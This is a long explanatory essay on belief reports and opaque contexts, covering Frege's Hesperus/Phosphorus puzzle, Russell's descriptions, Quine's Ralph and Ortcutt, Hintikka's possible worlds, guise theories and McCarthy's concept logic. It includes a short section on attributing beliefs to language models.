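# Belief Reports and Opaque Contexts: Why "x Believes That p" Does Not Settle What the Belief Is About, in People and in AI Systems

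## Belief reports and the two logical rules that fail inside them

A belief report is a sentence in which a speaker, the ascriber, states what someone or something believes, such as "Galileo believes that the earth moves". Two rules of inference work for most plain statements of fact, but after the words "believes that", either can lead from a truth to a falsehood. The first, substitution, replaces one name of a thing with another name of the same thing. The second, existential generalisation, goes from a statement about a named thing to the conclusion that there is something of which the statement holds. The German logician Gottlob Frege raised the difficulty about names in 1892, and philosophers still disagree about its source. Because these rules can fail, a true belief report can leave open which things the belief is about, and even whether there are any.

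### Propositional attitudes and that-clauses

Believing is one of many states that people report with a that-clause, which is the word "that" followed by a complete sentence. For example, Pia hopes that it will rain, and an investor expects that a recession is coming. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes, a term that many credit to Bertrand Russell, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*. On the standard view, the that-clause stands for a proposition, which is something true or false that speakers of different languages can both believe. If Galileo said "La terra si muove", he expressed the same belief as an English speaker who says "The Earth moves".

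English often leaves the that-clause implicit. "Jill wanted Jack to fall", for example, is close in meaning to "Jill wanted it to be the case that Jack falls". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* describes analyses of this kind as controversial, but a propositional attitude can be roughly characterized as a state that speakers report with a that-clause or an equivalent.

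A belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, and false otherwise. A desire is neither true nor false, but it is satisfied if the world matches it. People predict what others will do from what they believe and want. If Jay wants to avoid Sally and believes she will be at tonight's party, anyone who knows both facts will expect him to stay at home.

### A notation that shows the parts of a sentence

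Ordinary sentences hide some of the structure that inferences depend on, so logicians rewrite them in an artificial notation, a process called regimentation. *Chapter 23 Building blocks of FOL*, from the Open Logic Project's free textbook, illustrates the need for this with the argument that Willard is a logician and all logicians wear funny hats, so Willard wears a funny hat. If we replace each sentence with a single letter, the argument becomes "P, Q, so R", which doesn't show how the conclusion follows from the premises. To show that, the notation has to split sentences into parts, as first-order logic does.

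The table gives the parts, with the Superman story treated as fact and its characters as the things under discussion.

| Part | What it contributes | English sentence | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | picks out one thing | Superman can fly | F(s) |
| Predicate | a property or relation, with gaps for names | Superman caught Lois | C(s, l) |
| Identity | sameness of the things named | Superman is Clark Kent | s = c |
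| Existential quantifier | "there is at least one" | Someone can fly | ∃x F(x) |
| Universal quantifier | "every" | Everyone can fly | ∀x F(x) |

The letter x is a variable, a placeholder that works much like a pronoun. If F(x) means "x can fly", then ∃x F(x) means "there is at least one thing, x, such that x can fly". By convention, each name must refer to exactly one thing, though a thing may have several names or none.

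In the story, Superman works as a newspaper reporter under the name Clark Kent. His colleague Lois Lane doesn't know that they are the same man. Suppose she falls from a roof and he catches her. Then "Superman caught Lois" is true, and so is "Superman is Clark Kent". From s = c and C(s, l), substitution yields C(c, l), so "Clark Kent caught Lois" is also true. Lois would deny this, but she would be wrong, because the man who caught her is Clark, whatever she calls him.

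The rule lets us infer, from a = b and a sentence containing "a", the same sentence with "b" in place of "a". Quine (1943), in *Notes on Existence and Necessity*, illustrates the idea behind it with "Crassus heard Tully denounce Catiline". Tully is another name for Cicero. The sentence reports a relation among three men, and that relation holds whatever names we use for them.

Existential generalisation also works here. It lets us infer ∃x C(x, l) from C(s, l), which means that someone caught Lois. The Open Logic Project's *Chapter 36 Basic rules for FOL* lists this rule as "existential introduction". The rule works because anything true of the thing a name picks out is true of something.

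### The same two steps after "Lois believes that"

Lois has watched Superman fly, and she believes that Superman can fly. Ask her about Clark Kent and she will laugh. So it is natural to accept the first of these reports and reject the second:

- Lois believes that Superman can fly.
- Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly.

Yet we get the second from the first by the same step that worked for "caught". Both names still refer to the same man, and the identity statement is still true.

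Lois's ignorance of the identity does not block the substitution rule, which requires only that Superman be Clark Kent, not that she realise it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* points out, her ignorance explains why she does not draw the conclusion herself, but the logical problem remains. The rule would even imply that she has the knowledge she lacks. Lois surely realises that Superman is Superman, so if we replace the second "Superman" with "Clark Kent", it follows that she realises that Superman is Clark Kent.

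Secret identities are not essential to the problem. Quine imagines a man named Philip who believes that Tegucigalpa is in Nicaragua. Tegucigalpa is the capital of Honduras, but to report that Philip believes that the capital of Honduras is in Nicaragua would credit him with a much odder mistake than the one he made. (Some philosophers do accept the conclusions about Lois and Philip, and explain why they sound false.)

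Existential generalisation also fails inside belief reports. Suppose Lois leaves her notebook on a bus and decides that Superman's brother stole it, although Superman has no brother and nobody stole anything. "Lois believes that Superman's brother stole her notebook" is still true. Existential generalisation would let us infer "There is someone who Lois believes stole her notebook", which is false if she suspects nobody else. By contrast, "Superman's brother caught Lois" can be true only if Superman has a brother. The rule fails in the belief report because the report can be true even when a term inside its that-clause refers to nothing.

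Strictly speaking, existential generalization never applied to "Superman's brother", because first-order logic admits only names that refer to something. But this leaves a true belief report with no translation in which "Superman's brother" is a name. Quine argued that the inference is suspect even when the name does refer, as "Superman" does.

Philosophers call a position in a sentence opaque if replacing a term there with another term for the same thing can turn a truth into a falsehood, and transparent if it cannot. The clearest example of an opaque position is inside quotation marks. It is true that "Cicero" has six letters but false that "Tully" does, though both names refer to the same man. Quine found that positions after "knows that", "says that", "doubts that" and "is surprised that" are also opaque. Opacity is a property of positions, so one sentence can contain both kinds. In "Lois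 believes that Superman can fly", the position of "Superman" is opaque and that of "Lois" is transparent. If Lois is the best reporter in the city, then the best reporter in the city believes that Superman can fly.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mostly avoids the word "opacity" because it suggests a particular theory, that a name in a belief report does not refer in the normal way. The word does not imply that theory when it is used only as a label for the failure of substitution.

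### Why the truth of the clause is not enough

Some logical expressions, such as "and" and "it is not the case that", attach to whole sentences. They are truth-functional, which means that the truth or falsity of the result depends only on the truth or falsity of the sentences that go in. "It is not the case that snow is green" is true because "snow is green" is false, and any other false sentence would give the same result. If "Copernicus believed that" worked this way, a logician could treat belief reports with a two-line table and ignore the names inside the that-clause.

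No truth table can be written for "Copernicus believed that ...", because the same input would need two different outputs. The open textbook library LibreTexts contrasts two true clauses, "the earth revolves around the sun" and "the planetary orbits are ellipses". Copernicus believed the first but not the second, since he thought that the orbits were circles, so one belief report is true and the other is false. False clauses also produce both results. He believed that the orbits were circles, but he did not believe that the sun revolves around the earth.

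Contexts like these are intensional, which means that the truth of the whole sentence depends on more than what its words refer to and whether the sentences inside it are true. "Necessarily" also creates an intensional context, since some truths are necessary and others are not. But two sentences with the same truth value in all possible circumstances can replace each other after "necessarily" without changing the truth of the whole. Belief reports don't always allow this. Many people believe that 7 + 5 = 12 but have never thought about whether 17 × 19 = 323, though both are true in all possible circumstances.

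### Inside or outside the that-clause

A quantifier can stand in either of two places in a belief report, and the choice matters a good deal. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, takes the sentence "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" and separates two things it might mean:

∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)

Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy)

If the quantifier is outside the belief clause, the sentence means that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy, so he has a suspect. If it is inside, the sentence means that Ralph believes there are spies, as nearly everybody does, and he need not suspect anyone. Quine calls the first sense relational and the second notional. A relational report ties the believer to a particular thing, while a notional report gives the whole thought without doing so. Many authors use the Latin terms *de re* ("about the thing")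 and *de dicto* ("about what is said") for the same contrast.

Reports of desire are ambiguous in the same way. Someone who wants a sloop may want a particular one, or may just want, in Quine's phrase, "relief from slooplessness". Spanish marks the difference in the mood of the verb. *Procuro un perro que habla*, with the indicative, means that the speaker is looking for a particular talking dog. With the subjunctive *hable*, it means that any talking dog would do.

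Descriptions behave the same way as "someone". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Lois believes that the extraterrestrial who works at the Daily Planet likes her". As a notional report, in which the words have to fit Lois's thought, this is false, because she does not think the paper employs any extraterrestrials. The report becomes true if the description is moved to the front: "Of the extraterrestrial who works at the Daily Planet, Lois believes that he likes her". That extraterrestrial is Clark, and Lois believes that Clark likes her. Here the description is the ascriber's way of picking out Clark, so the report can be true even though Lois would reject the description. Much confusion about what somebody believes comes from mistaking the ascriber's words for words the believer would accept.

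Moving a name to the front has a similar effect. "Superman is someone who Lois believes can fly" seems to stay true when "Clark Kent" replaces "Superman", which suggests that the position outside the clause is transparent. The formula with ∃ outside the clause may still not make sense as it stands. Quine came to regard it as nonsense and replaced it with a different construction.

### What a report requires to exist

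Regimentation helps us check what a statement implies, including what must exist for it to be true. "Ctesias is hunting unicorns" can be true of a misguided hunter. Translated as "there is an x such that x is a unicorn and Ctesias is hunting x", it is false because there are no unicorns. The notional translation, "Ctesias strives that ∃x (x is a unicorn and Ctesias finds x)", requires a hunter with a certain aim but no unicorns. The English sentence gives little sign of the difference, and someone who picks the wrong translation will draw a conclusion about the world from a fact about Ctesias. Quine based a general criterion on this connection between quantifiers and existence, by which the things a theory must recognise as existing are those its quantifiers range over.

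### "The model believes that p"

The believer in a belief report can also be a machine. A language model is a program that takes a text, the prompt, and calculates how probable each possible next fragment of text is. The calculation depends on a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, which developers first adjust by training the model to predict the next fragment in an enormous body of writing. To produce an answer, the software usually samples, which means that it picks a fragment at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. One prompt can therefore lead to different outputs. Developers then usually train the weights further to make the model a usable assistant, for instance on examples of good answers or on ratings of the model's own answers. Researchers who study these models write that "the model believes that p". Whether anything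 in the weights or outputs counts as belief is disputed, but the sentence is a belief report either way, and both rules can still fail inside it. "The model believes that someone is testing it" is ambiguous in the same way as the report of Ralph's belief about spies. It may mean that there is a particular person whom the model believes to be testing it, or only that the model believes that a test is under way.

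## The evening star and the morning star: swapping names in a belief report

Hesperus is an old Greek name for the evening star, the bright light that appears in the west after sunset. Phosphorus is the matching name for the morning star, which appears in the east before dawn. Both are the planet Venus, which shows itself in the evening for some months and in the morning for others. Suppose that Ruth has watched both lights, has learned both names, and takes them to be names of two different stars. She accepts "Hesperus is visible in the evening" and rejects "Phosphorus is visible in the evening". Consider two reports about her:

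- The Hesperus report: Ruth believes that Hesperus is visible in the evening.
- The Phosphorus report: Ruth believes that Phosphorus is visible in the evening.

Most people would call the Hesperus report true and the Phosphorus report false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two arguments for this view. The first relies on disquotation, the principle that a competent speaker who sincerely and reflectively accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. Ruth accepts "Phosphorus is not visible in the evening", so she believes that. If we could swap the names in the Hesperus report, she would also believe that Phosphorus is visible in the evening, and so would believe a proposition and its negation. Yet Ruth isn't irrational, because she couldn't discover the mistake by reflection without learning some astronomy. The second argument adds a converse principle, that a speaker who rejects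 a sentence does not believe what it expresses. By that principle the Phosphorus report is false, but anyone who allows the swap must also call it true.

These arguments conflict with a simple view of names, on which a name contributes only the thing it refers to. If that view is right, the two that-clauses express the same proposition about Venus, and Ruth cannot believe one without the other. That leaves three options, each of which has defenders: the simple view is wrong, the Phosphorus report is true after all, or a belief report is about more than a believer and a proposition.

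### Names that refer to senses

Frege rejected the simple view and distinguished a name's reference, the thing it stands for, from its sense, the way that thing is presented (its mode of presentation). "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" have the same reference but different senses. This difference also explains why "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial while "Hesperus is Phosphorus" reports a discovery.

On Frege's theory, a name after "believes that" refers to the sense it ordinarily expresses, not to its usual reference. The Hesperus report therefore relates Ruth to a thought that contains the evening-star sense, and the Phosphorus report relates her to a thought that contains the morning-star sense. She accepts only the first thought, so the theory correctly makes the first report true and the second false. The substitution rule still holds, because it allows a swap only between terms that refer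 to the same thing, and inside these that-clauses the two names refer to different senses.

Some philosophers object that words refer to the same things inside a that-clause as outside it, a thesis called semantic innocence. Take "Venus is a planet, and Ruth believes that it is visible in the evening". The pronoun gets its reference from "Venus", outside the clause, so it seems to refer to a planet and not to a sense. A Fregean can read the sentence as saying that some sense presents Venus, and that Ruth believes the thought made up of that sense and the sense of "is visible in the evening". Or the Fregean can give up the claim that reference shifts inside the clause, and say instead that the verb operates directly on the senses of the words there. Quine's example "Giorgione was so-called because of his size" shows how a sentence can depend on more than what its words refer to. The name refers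 to the painter, but replacing it with his other name, "Barbarelli", makes the sentence false, because "so" refers to the name itself.

Fregeans have a harder time with reports in which the ascriber thinks of the object differently from the believer. Suppose an astronomer points at Venus at dawn and tells a colleague, "Ruth believes that that is visible in the evening". The report seems fair, even though Ruth's belief does not involve thinking of the planet as it appears at dawn. Similarly, "Thousands of people believe that Hesperus is visible in the evening" can be true even if those thousands share no single way of thinking of Venus. A Fregean can require only that the believer's sense be suitably similar to the ascriber's. But this similarity must be looser than sameness of sense and stricter than sameness of reference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia grants that such a relation may be very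 hard to find.

The best-known objection concerns reports inside reports, such as "Tom believes that Ruth believes that Hesperus is visible in the evening". Skiba, in *Frege's Infinite Hierarchy of Senses*, sets out the usual reasoning. In a simple belief report, "Hesperus" refers to its customary sense. Since sense determines reference for Frege, a name with a new reference must also have a new sense, its indirect sense. When the report is itself placed after "Tom believes that", the name refers to this indirect sense, and so needs a third sense. We can keep adding believers forever, so a single name has infinitely many senses. Davidson objected that nobody could learn such a language.

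Tyler Burge and Saul Kripke replied that the senses need not be independent of one another. If each one fixes the next, a speaker has to grasp only the customary sense and a rule for moving up the series. Skiba agrees that this makes the language learnable, but argues that it also makes the extra senses unnecessary. The first shift is useful because two names with the same reference can differ in sense. But if each sense fixes the next, names that refer to the same thing after one "believes that" also do so after two or twenty, so the later shifts never distinguish anything. Skiba therefore proposes a single shift, however many times "believes that" is repeated. Some philosophers welcome the hierarchy, and Skiba's longer paper *On Indirect Sense and Reference* (2014) counts Burge, Parsons, Kripke and Künne among them. Georgalis, in *On Frege's Supposed Hierarchy of Senses*, denies that Frege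 was committed to it. Since one shift seems to be enough, the regress seems to be a smaller problem for Frege than the case of the astronomer pointing at dawn.

### Names as descriptions

Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, tried to do without senses. In his example, George IV wished to know whether Walter Scott was the author of *Waverley*, a novel published anonymously. Scott was the author, so substituting "Scott" for "the author of *Waverley*" yields that George IV wished to know whether Scott was Scott, but "an interest in the law of identity can hardly be attributed" to him.

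Russell answers that "the author of *Waverley*" does not stand for anything on its own. "The author of *Waverley* was a man" means that exactly one entity wrote *Waverley*, and that entity was a man. When we write the sentence out in full, the phrase disappears, leaving nothing for "Scott" to replace.

Russell treats the name "Apollo" as short for a description, "the sun-god". We can do the same for Ruth's names. Let M(x) mean "x is the brightest star-like light in the east before dawn" and E(x) mean "x is visible in the evening". The Phosphorus report then has two readings:

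Ruth believes that ∃x (M(x) ∧ ∀y (M(y) → y = x) ∧ E(x))

∃x (M(x) ∧ ∀y (M(y) → y = x) ∧ Ruth believes that E(x))

The part with ∀y ensures that nothing else fits the description. If the description is inside the that-clause (Russell's "secondary occurrence", now usually called narrow scope), the report is false, because Ruth does not think the light she sees at dawn is visible in the evening. If the description is outside the that-clause ("primary occurrence", or wide scope), the report is true, because that light is Venus, and Ruth believes of Venus that it is visible in the evening.

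Russell illustrates scope with a guest who tells a yacht's owner, "I thought your yacht was larger than it is", and gets the reply, "No, my yacht is not larger than it is". The guest meant that the size he had expected was greater than the yacht's actual size. The owner replies as if the guest had thought that the yacht was larger than itself, which is impossible.

Scope gives Russell's theory an advantage over Frege's simple theory. It explains why we ordinarily judge the Phosphorus report false, and also why the astronomer's report at dawn is true when read with wide scope. But the wide-scope reading requires a quantifier outside the that-clause to bind a variable inside it, which Quine thought made no sense.

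Kripke attacked the assumption that a name is short for a description. Suppose "Hesperus" means "the brightest star-like light visible in the evening". Then "Hesperus might never have been visible in the evening" is a contradiction if we read the description within the scope of "might". But the sentence is true, since Venus could have had a different orbit. Defenders of Russell can avoid the contradiction by giving the description wide scope over "might". But to make the Phosphorus report false, they have to give it narrow scope under "believes", and they need a reason for treating the two cases differently.

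Kripke also argued that people often use a name without knowing any description that fits only its bearer. A child who has been told only that Hesperus is "something in the sky" can still wonder whether it is hot. In Kripke's view, a name is tied to its bearer by a real connection between the use of the name and the object, such as a chain of speakers who passed the name on. If that is right, there is no suitable description to put inside the that-clause for many believers.

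### Belief as truth in every open possibility

In 1962 the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka gave belief the kind of treatment that logicians were giving to necessity. It relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. The clause for belief is:

"a believes that p" is true in a world w if and only if p is true in every world compatible with what a believes in w.

A world is compatible with a person's beliefs if everything the person believes is true in that world. The table shows two worlds compatible with Ruth's beliefs about the two lights, and the actual world, which is not compatible with them.

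| World | Bright light at dusk | Bright light at dawn | Visible in the evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Venus | Venus | Venus |
| A | Venus | Mercury | Venus, not Mercury |
| B | Mercury | Venus | Mercury, not Venus |

"The bright light at dusk is visible in the evening" is true in both A and B, so by Hintikka's clause Ruth believes it. "The bright light at dawn is visible in the evening" is false in both, so she does not believe it. Descriptions cause no trouble here because they can pick out different things in different worlds. Two descriptions that in fact fit Venus can therefore pick out two different objects in the worlds that represent Ruth's beliefs.

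Names do cause trouble if Kripke is right that they are rigid, meaning that a name refers to the same thing in every world where that thing exists. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" then both refer to Venus in A and in B. Both that-clauses are true in A and false in B, so both reports about Ruth are false, even the Hesperus report. If we keep only worlds like A, both reports are true. No selection of worlds makes one report true and the other false.

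The problem gets worse if Ruth says, as she would, "Hesperus is not Phosphorus". If the names are rigid, that sentence is true in no world, because there is no world in which Venus is not Venus. So if Ruth believes it, no world is compatible with her beliefs. Every sentence is then true in all the compatible worlds, because there are none in which it could be false, and the account implies that Ruth believes everything.

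Another problem has nothing to do with names. If q follows logically from p, then q is true in every world where p is true. So if Ruth believes p, then q is true in all the worlds compatible with her beliefs, and by the clause she believes q too. The clause therefore implies that she believes everything that follows from her beliefs, as well as every truth of logic and mathematics. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a five-year-old who knows that 2 + 2 = 4. Arithmetic is also incomplete, which means, roughly, that no reasonable list of axioms proves all its truths. Both facts hold in every world, so by the clause the child also believes that arithmetic is incomplete.

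One response is that the clause describes an ideal reasoner, or what people's beliefs commit them to. That may be the right subject for some purposes, but the reports about Ruth are not about an ideal reasoner. Robert Stalnaker, who accepts that propositions are sets of worlds, suggested treating much of this ignorance as ignorance about language. On his view, Ruth doesn't know which planet people call "Phosphorus", and that varies from world to world. This is quite convincing for Ruth, but less so for a mathematician who understands every symbol in a conjecture and has not yet found the proof.

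### Accepting the swap

Nathan Salmon and Scott Soames keep the simple view of names and accept its consequence that the Hesperus and Phosphorus reports mean the same thing, so if one is true, both are. On their view, substitution works after "believes that" just as it does after "caught", and people are wrong to think otherwise.

The theory separates what someone believes from how she believes it. The proposition that Venus is visible in the evening has Venus itself as a part, and Ruth can meet it in more than one way. Salmon calls these ways guises. Ruth believes the proposition p if there is at least one guise under which she accepts it:

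Ruth believes p if and only if ∃g (Ruth grasps p under g ∧ Ruth accepts p under g)

Ruth accepts the proposition under the guise that goes with "Hesperus is visible in the evening". Accepting a proposition under one guise is enough to believe it, so she believes it even though she rejects the same proposition under the guise that goes with "Phosphorus is visible in the evening".

Both arguments for the ordinary judgement then fail. Ruth does believe a proposition and its negation, but under different guises, and only someone who believed both under the same guise would be irrational. The other argument relies on the principle that rejecting a sentence shows lack of belief, but Ruth's rejection shows only that there is a guise under which she does not accept the proposition. We can't infer from this that she doesn't believe it at all, just as we can't infer that Sally did not go to school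 because she did not go by bus.

Most defenders explain why the Phosphorus report sounds false by appealing to what a speaker suggests without saying it. "John is sober today" can be true of a man who never drinks, but it suggests that he drinks on other days. Similarly, someone who utters the Phosphorus report suggests that Ruth would accept the words "Phosphorus is visible in the evening". That suggestion is false, and hearers mistake it for what the speaker said.

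The comparison is imperfect. Anyone who hears the remark about John can work out the suggestion from what the speaker said, and can explain how the two differ. Ordinary speakers do not seem to realise that the two reports about Ruth say the same thing, so it is hard to see how they could work out a suggestion from that fact. Defenders can reply that people confuse what someone believes with how she believes it. David Braun, who also holds that both reports are true, traces the judgement to the difference between the plain sentences about Hesperus and Phosphorus rather than to suggestions about guises.

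The choice of name also affects what a reader would predict Ruth will do. If she wants to show a friend Hesperus, she will go out at dusk, but if she wants to show him Phosphorus, she will set an alarm. Someone who took the Phosphorus report at face value would wrongly expect her to look for Phosphorus at dusk. On this theory the report is true, but its content leaves out the information that would prevent this mistake. That information has to come from what the report suggests, so the theory depends heavily on its account of suggestions.

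Swapping names produces stranger results in comparisons. If Ruth believes that Hesperus is brighter than Phosphorus, substitution implies that she believes that Hesperus is brighter than Hesperus. Salmon and Thomas McKay reply that this differs from believing that Hesperus is brighter than itself, because being brighter than Hesperus and being brighter than oneself are different properties.

Stephen Schiffer objected to Salmon and Soames's theory by applying it to the people who make belief reports. Most readers believe that Ruth believes that Hesperus is visible in the evening, and also believe that Ruth does not believe that Phosphorus is. The theory implies that these readers believe a proposition and its negation. Ruth had an excuse for doing so, because she had two ways of thinking of Venus and did not know that both were of the same planet. The readers don't seem irrational either,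 but they know that Hesperus is Phosphorus, so they don't have her excuse. Salmon and Braun have both replied to Schiffer, and the dispute is about what else could excuse the readers.

### Reference that no word carries

In *The Prince and the Phone Booth*, Crimmins and Perry (1989) try to reconcile three claims: that the names refer simply to Venus, that both that-clauses express the same proposition, and that the Hesperus report is true while the Phosphorus report is false. Their title refers partly to Mark Twain's novel in which a prince changes places with a pauper. Miles Hendon meets the prince in rags and does not bow. A sensible reader would say of the boy that Miles did not believe that *he* was of royal blood, but did believe that Edward Tudor was. Crimmins and Perry want both reports to be true, although "he" and "Edward Tudor" refer to the same boy.

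On their account, beliefs are concrete things in the head. Like headaches, they begin and end, and they have causes and effects. Their parts include ideas of properties and notions of things. Ruth formed one notion of Venus at dusk and another at dawn, and has never linked them. Both are notions of Venus because Venus was the thing in front of her when she formed each one.

The Hesperus report then says that there is a belief b that meets three conditions:

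- b belongs to Ruth at the time in question.
- b has as its content the proposition that Venus is visible in the evening.
- b contains Ruth's dusk notion of Venus.

Ruth has a belief like that. The Phosphorus report is about a belief involving her dawn notion instead of her dusk notion, and she has no such belief. No word in either sentence refers to a notion. Crimmins and Perry compare this with saying "it's raining": the speaker makes a claim about a place, although no word in the sentence stands for one. The choice of name usually indicates which notion the speaker has in mind, but other features of the conversation can also indicate this. The account can therefore cover Kripke's puzzle about a man called Pierre, which arises without any substitution of names.

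Schiffer objected that the account does not fit the grammar of "believes". The verb connects a subject with a that-clause, but the account requires a three-place relation among a believer, a proposition and a way of thinking. Crimmins and Perry accept that the verb has only two places but hold that the relation has three. Peter Ludlow defended this kind of view against Schiffer, who then replied.

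The objection matters because without some limit, speakers could add almost anything to what a sentence says. If you arranged it beforehand, you could use "2 + 2 = 4" to let a friend know that you are going to the shop, but the sentence does not say that. A natural limit is to require that every part of what is said correspond to some part of the sentence, and Crimmins and Perry's notions do not meet that requirement.

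Mark Richard's theory passes this test because it makes the meaning of "believes" depend on context. Each conversation has standards for how closely the ascriber's words must match the believer's thoughts, and "believes" expresses a different relation when those standards change. Crimmins (1992) contrasts this with his own view, on which the speaker tacitly refers to the believer's representations. Richard's theory has trouble with confused ascribers. Suppose Lois applies one standard to Superman's beliefs about a criminal and an incompatible one to Clark Kent's. Because Superman and Clark are the same person, both standards apply to him, and none of his thoughts can satisfy both. Everything she says about his beliefs in those words is therefore false on Richard's theory, even when it seems obviously true.

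### Telephone numbers and concepts of them

John McCarthy, a computer scientist and a founder of artificial intelligence, came to Frege's problem from programming. A program that has to reach someone by telephone must reason about who knows the number. McCarthy (1979), in *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions*, starts from the difference between "Pat dialled Mike's telephone number" and "Pat knows Mike's telephone number". If Mary has the same number as Mike, the first sentence implies that Pat dialled Mary's number, whether Pat realised it or not, but the second does not imply that Pat knows Mary's number.

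Logicians had usually handled knowledge and belief by adding an operator to the logic, as Hintikka did, or by using quotation marks, as Quine did when he replaced propositions with sentences. Both approaches required them to restrict substitution. McCarthy leaves first-order logic and its substitution rule unchanged, but adds concepts to the things the logic is about, so that it covers concepts of people and telephone numbers as well as the people and numbers themselves. He uses separate words for a thing and its concept, capitalizing the latter, whereas Frege uses one word that shifts between a thing and its sense.

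| Expression | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| mike | Mike himself |
| Mike | the concept of Mike |
| telephone mike | Mike's telephone number |
| Telephone Mike | the concept of Mike's telephone number |
| denot X | the thing that X is a concept of |
| Know(Pat, X) | the proposition that Pat knows the value of X |
| true Q | the truth value of the proposition Q; we write this to assert Q |

Dialling is a relation between a person and a number, so in this notation the inference about dialling is an ordinary substitution:

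dialled(pat, telephone mike)

telephone mary = telephone mike

So dialled(pat, telephone mary)

Knowing is a relation between a person and a concept. "Pat knows Mike's telephone number" becomes:

true Know(Pat, Telephone Mike)

To reach "true Know(Pat, Telephone Mary)" by substitution, we would need "Telephone Mary = Telephone Mike", which says that the two concepts are one and the same. All we have is that the concepts have the same denotation:

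denot Telephone Mary = denot Telephone Mike

McCarthy also writes this as "true Equal(Telephone Mary, Telephone Mike)". The unwanted conclusion does not follow, even though the substitution rule applies without exception. It would follow, given suitable axioms about knowledge, if Pat knew that the numbers were the same. McCarthy writes that as "true K(Pat, Equal(Telephone Mary, Telephone Mike))", where K stands for knowing that something is so.

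McCarthy distinguishes transparent from opaque positions through his axioms. He makes the knower's position transparent by adopting the axiom that if two concepts P1 and P2 have the same denotation, then Know(P1, X) and Know(P2, X) have the same truth value for every X. He adopts no such axiom for the position of the thing known, which leaves it opaque.

Ruth's case involves two concepts of one planet. We write "denot Hesperus = venus" and "denot Phosphorus = venus", then assert "true Believe(Ruth, Visible Hesperus)" and deny "true Believe(Ruth, Visible Phosphorus)". This is a contradiction only if we also assume that the two concepts are identical ("Hesperus = Phosphorus"). McCarthy treats Cicero and Tully in the same way.

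The notation can also express what Russell expressed with scope. McCarthy's example is that Kepler knew, of a certain number, that it is composite (not prime), where that number is in fact the number of planets. When McCarthy wrote, the number was nine. A function called Concept1 goes from a number to a standard concept of it, so "Concept1 denot Number Planets" takes us from the concept of the number of planets to the number nine, and from there to the standard concept of nine. This formula is true, because Kepler knew that nine is composite:

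true Knew(Kepler, Composite Concept1 denot Number Planets)

"true Knew(Kepler, Composite Number Planets)" is false. (Kepler thought that there were six planets. Six is composite too, so he would have been right by luck, which isn't knowledge.)

McCarthy wanted a program to draw conclusions from such formulas. In one trial, it took about fifteen steps to prove that Joe will know Mike's number from the premises that Pat knows the number and wants Joe to know it. McCarthy did not think people or well-designed programs would reason this way each time.

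The formalism works whatever concepts turn out to be, and McCarthy leaves that question open, though he expects the word "concept" to make readers nervous. But a user of the system has to decide when two concepts are the same, and the decision affects which beliefs the system attributes to people. If all logically equivalent propositions count as one, anyone who believes one of them believes them all by substitution, which brings back part of logical omniscience. If propositions count as different whenever their formulas differ, someone could believe that Hesperus is Phosphorus without believing that Phosphorus is Hesperus. McCarthy expected both options to need study.

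The account of knowing what something is has a similar gap. McCarthy suggests that Pat knows Mike's telephone number if there is some standard concept that Pat knows the number equals. The obvious choice for a telephone number is the string of digits. McCarthy admits that it is not obvious what to say about knowing a person, and the same is true of a planet. Ruth has one concept of Venus from dusk and another from dawn, and there is no more reason to treat one as standard than the other.

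## Ralph and Ortcutt: believing something of a particular person

Ernest is a sportsman in Africa, and he is hunting lions. Usually that means that any lion will do, but he could be after one in particular, perhaps an animal that has escaped from a circus. Quine opens his 1956 paper with this ambiguity and with the similar case of wanting a sloop. To bring it out he expands the verbs, so that hunting becomes striving to find and wanting becomes wishing to have. A quantifier can then go outside or inside the that-clause, as in the two readings of the report about Ralph and spies:

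∃x (x is a lion ∧ Ernest strives that Ernest finds x)

Ernest strives that ∃x (x is a lion ∧ Ernest finds x)

Only the first requires a particular lion. The same distinction applies to Witold's wish for a president. He may have a candidate in mind, or he may just want his country to have a presidential form of government.

In all the relational versions, a quantifier outside the that-clause binds a variable inside it, which is called quantifying in. Quine thought this made no sense and told a story to show why.

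### The man in the brown hat

Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat, in circumstances that make him suspect the man is a spy. He also vaguely knows of Bernard J. Ortcutt, a grey-haired pillar of the community whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach. Ralph would sincerely say, "Bernard J. Ortcutt is no spy". He doesn't know that the man in the brown hat is Ortcutt.

Does Ralph believe of Ortcutt that he is a spy? Suppose that he does. Then "Ralph believes that x is a spy" is true of the man himself, whatever we call him. We may as well call him "Ortcutt", so Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy. But he sincerely denies the sentence "Ortcutt is a spy". We therefore have to accept a statement of this form, with the same sentence in both gaps:

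Ralph sincerely denies "...", and Ralph believes that ...

Suppose instead that we refuse to accept any such statement, and let Ralph's beliefs follow what he is prepared to say. Then both of these reports are true:

- Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy.
- Ralph does not believe that the man seen at the beach is a spy.

Each description picks out Ortcutt. If the reports related Ralph to Ortcutt, one would affirm the relation that the other denies. Quine concluded that they are compatible only because a description inside a "that" clause does not serve simply to refer to Ortcutt, so neither report as a whole is about him. But then we can't make sense of "There is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy" if we write it as ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy). The value of x has to be a man, with no particular description of him specified. Ralph accepts the thought under one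 description of Ortcutt and rejects it under another, and the formula does not indicate which description to use.

We could read the quantifier as ranging over words, so that the formula means "some expression yields a true sentence when we put it in place of x". Cohen (2008), in *Quine*, a set of course notes on the paper, points out that this reading makes sense but is too weak. Some expression may yield a true sentence even if Ralph has nobody in mind.

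So Quine's dilemma is that either Ralph believes something he understands and sincerely denies, or an ordinary sentence about suspects is nonsense. Critics have attacked both sides of it. Crawford (2008), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes: Quine Revisited*, notes that Quine gives no reason for denying that someone can believe what he sincerely denies. Salmon (1995), in *Relational Belief*, accepts that someone can, as his theory of names requires. In his view, Ralph does believe that Ortcutt is a spy, however strongly he denies it.

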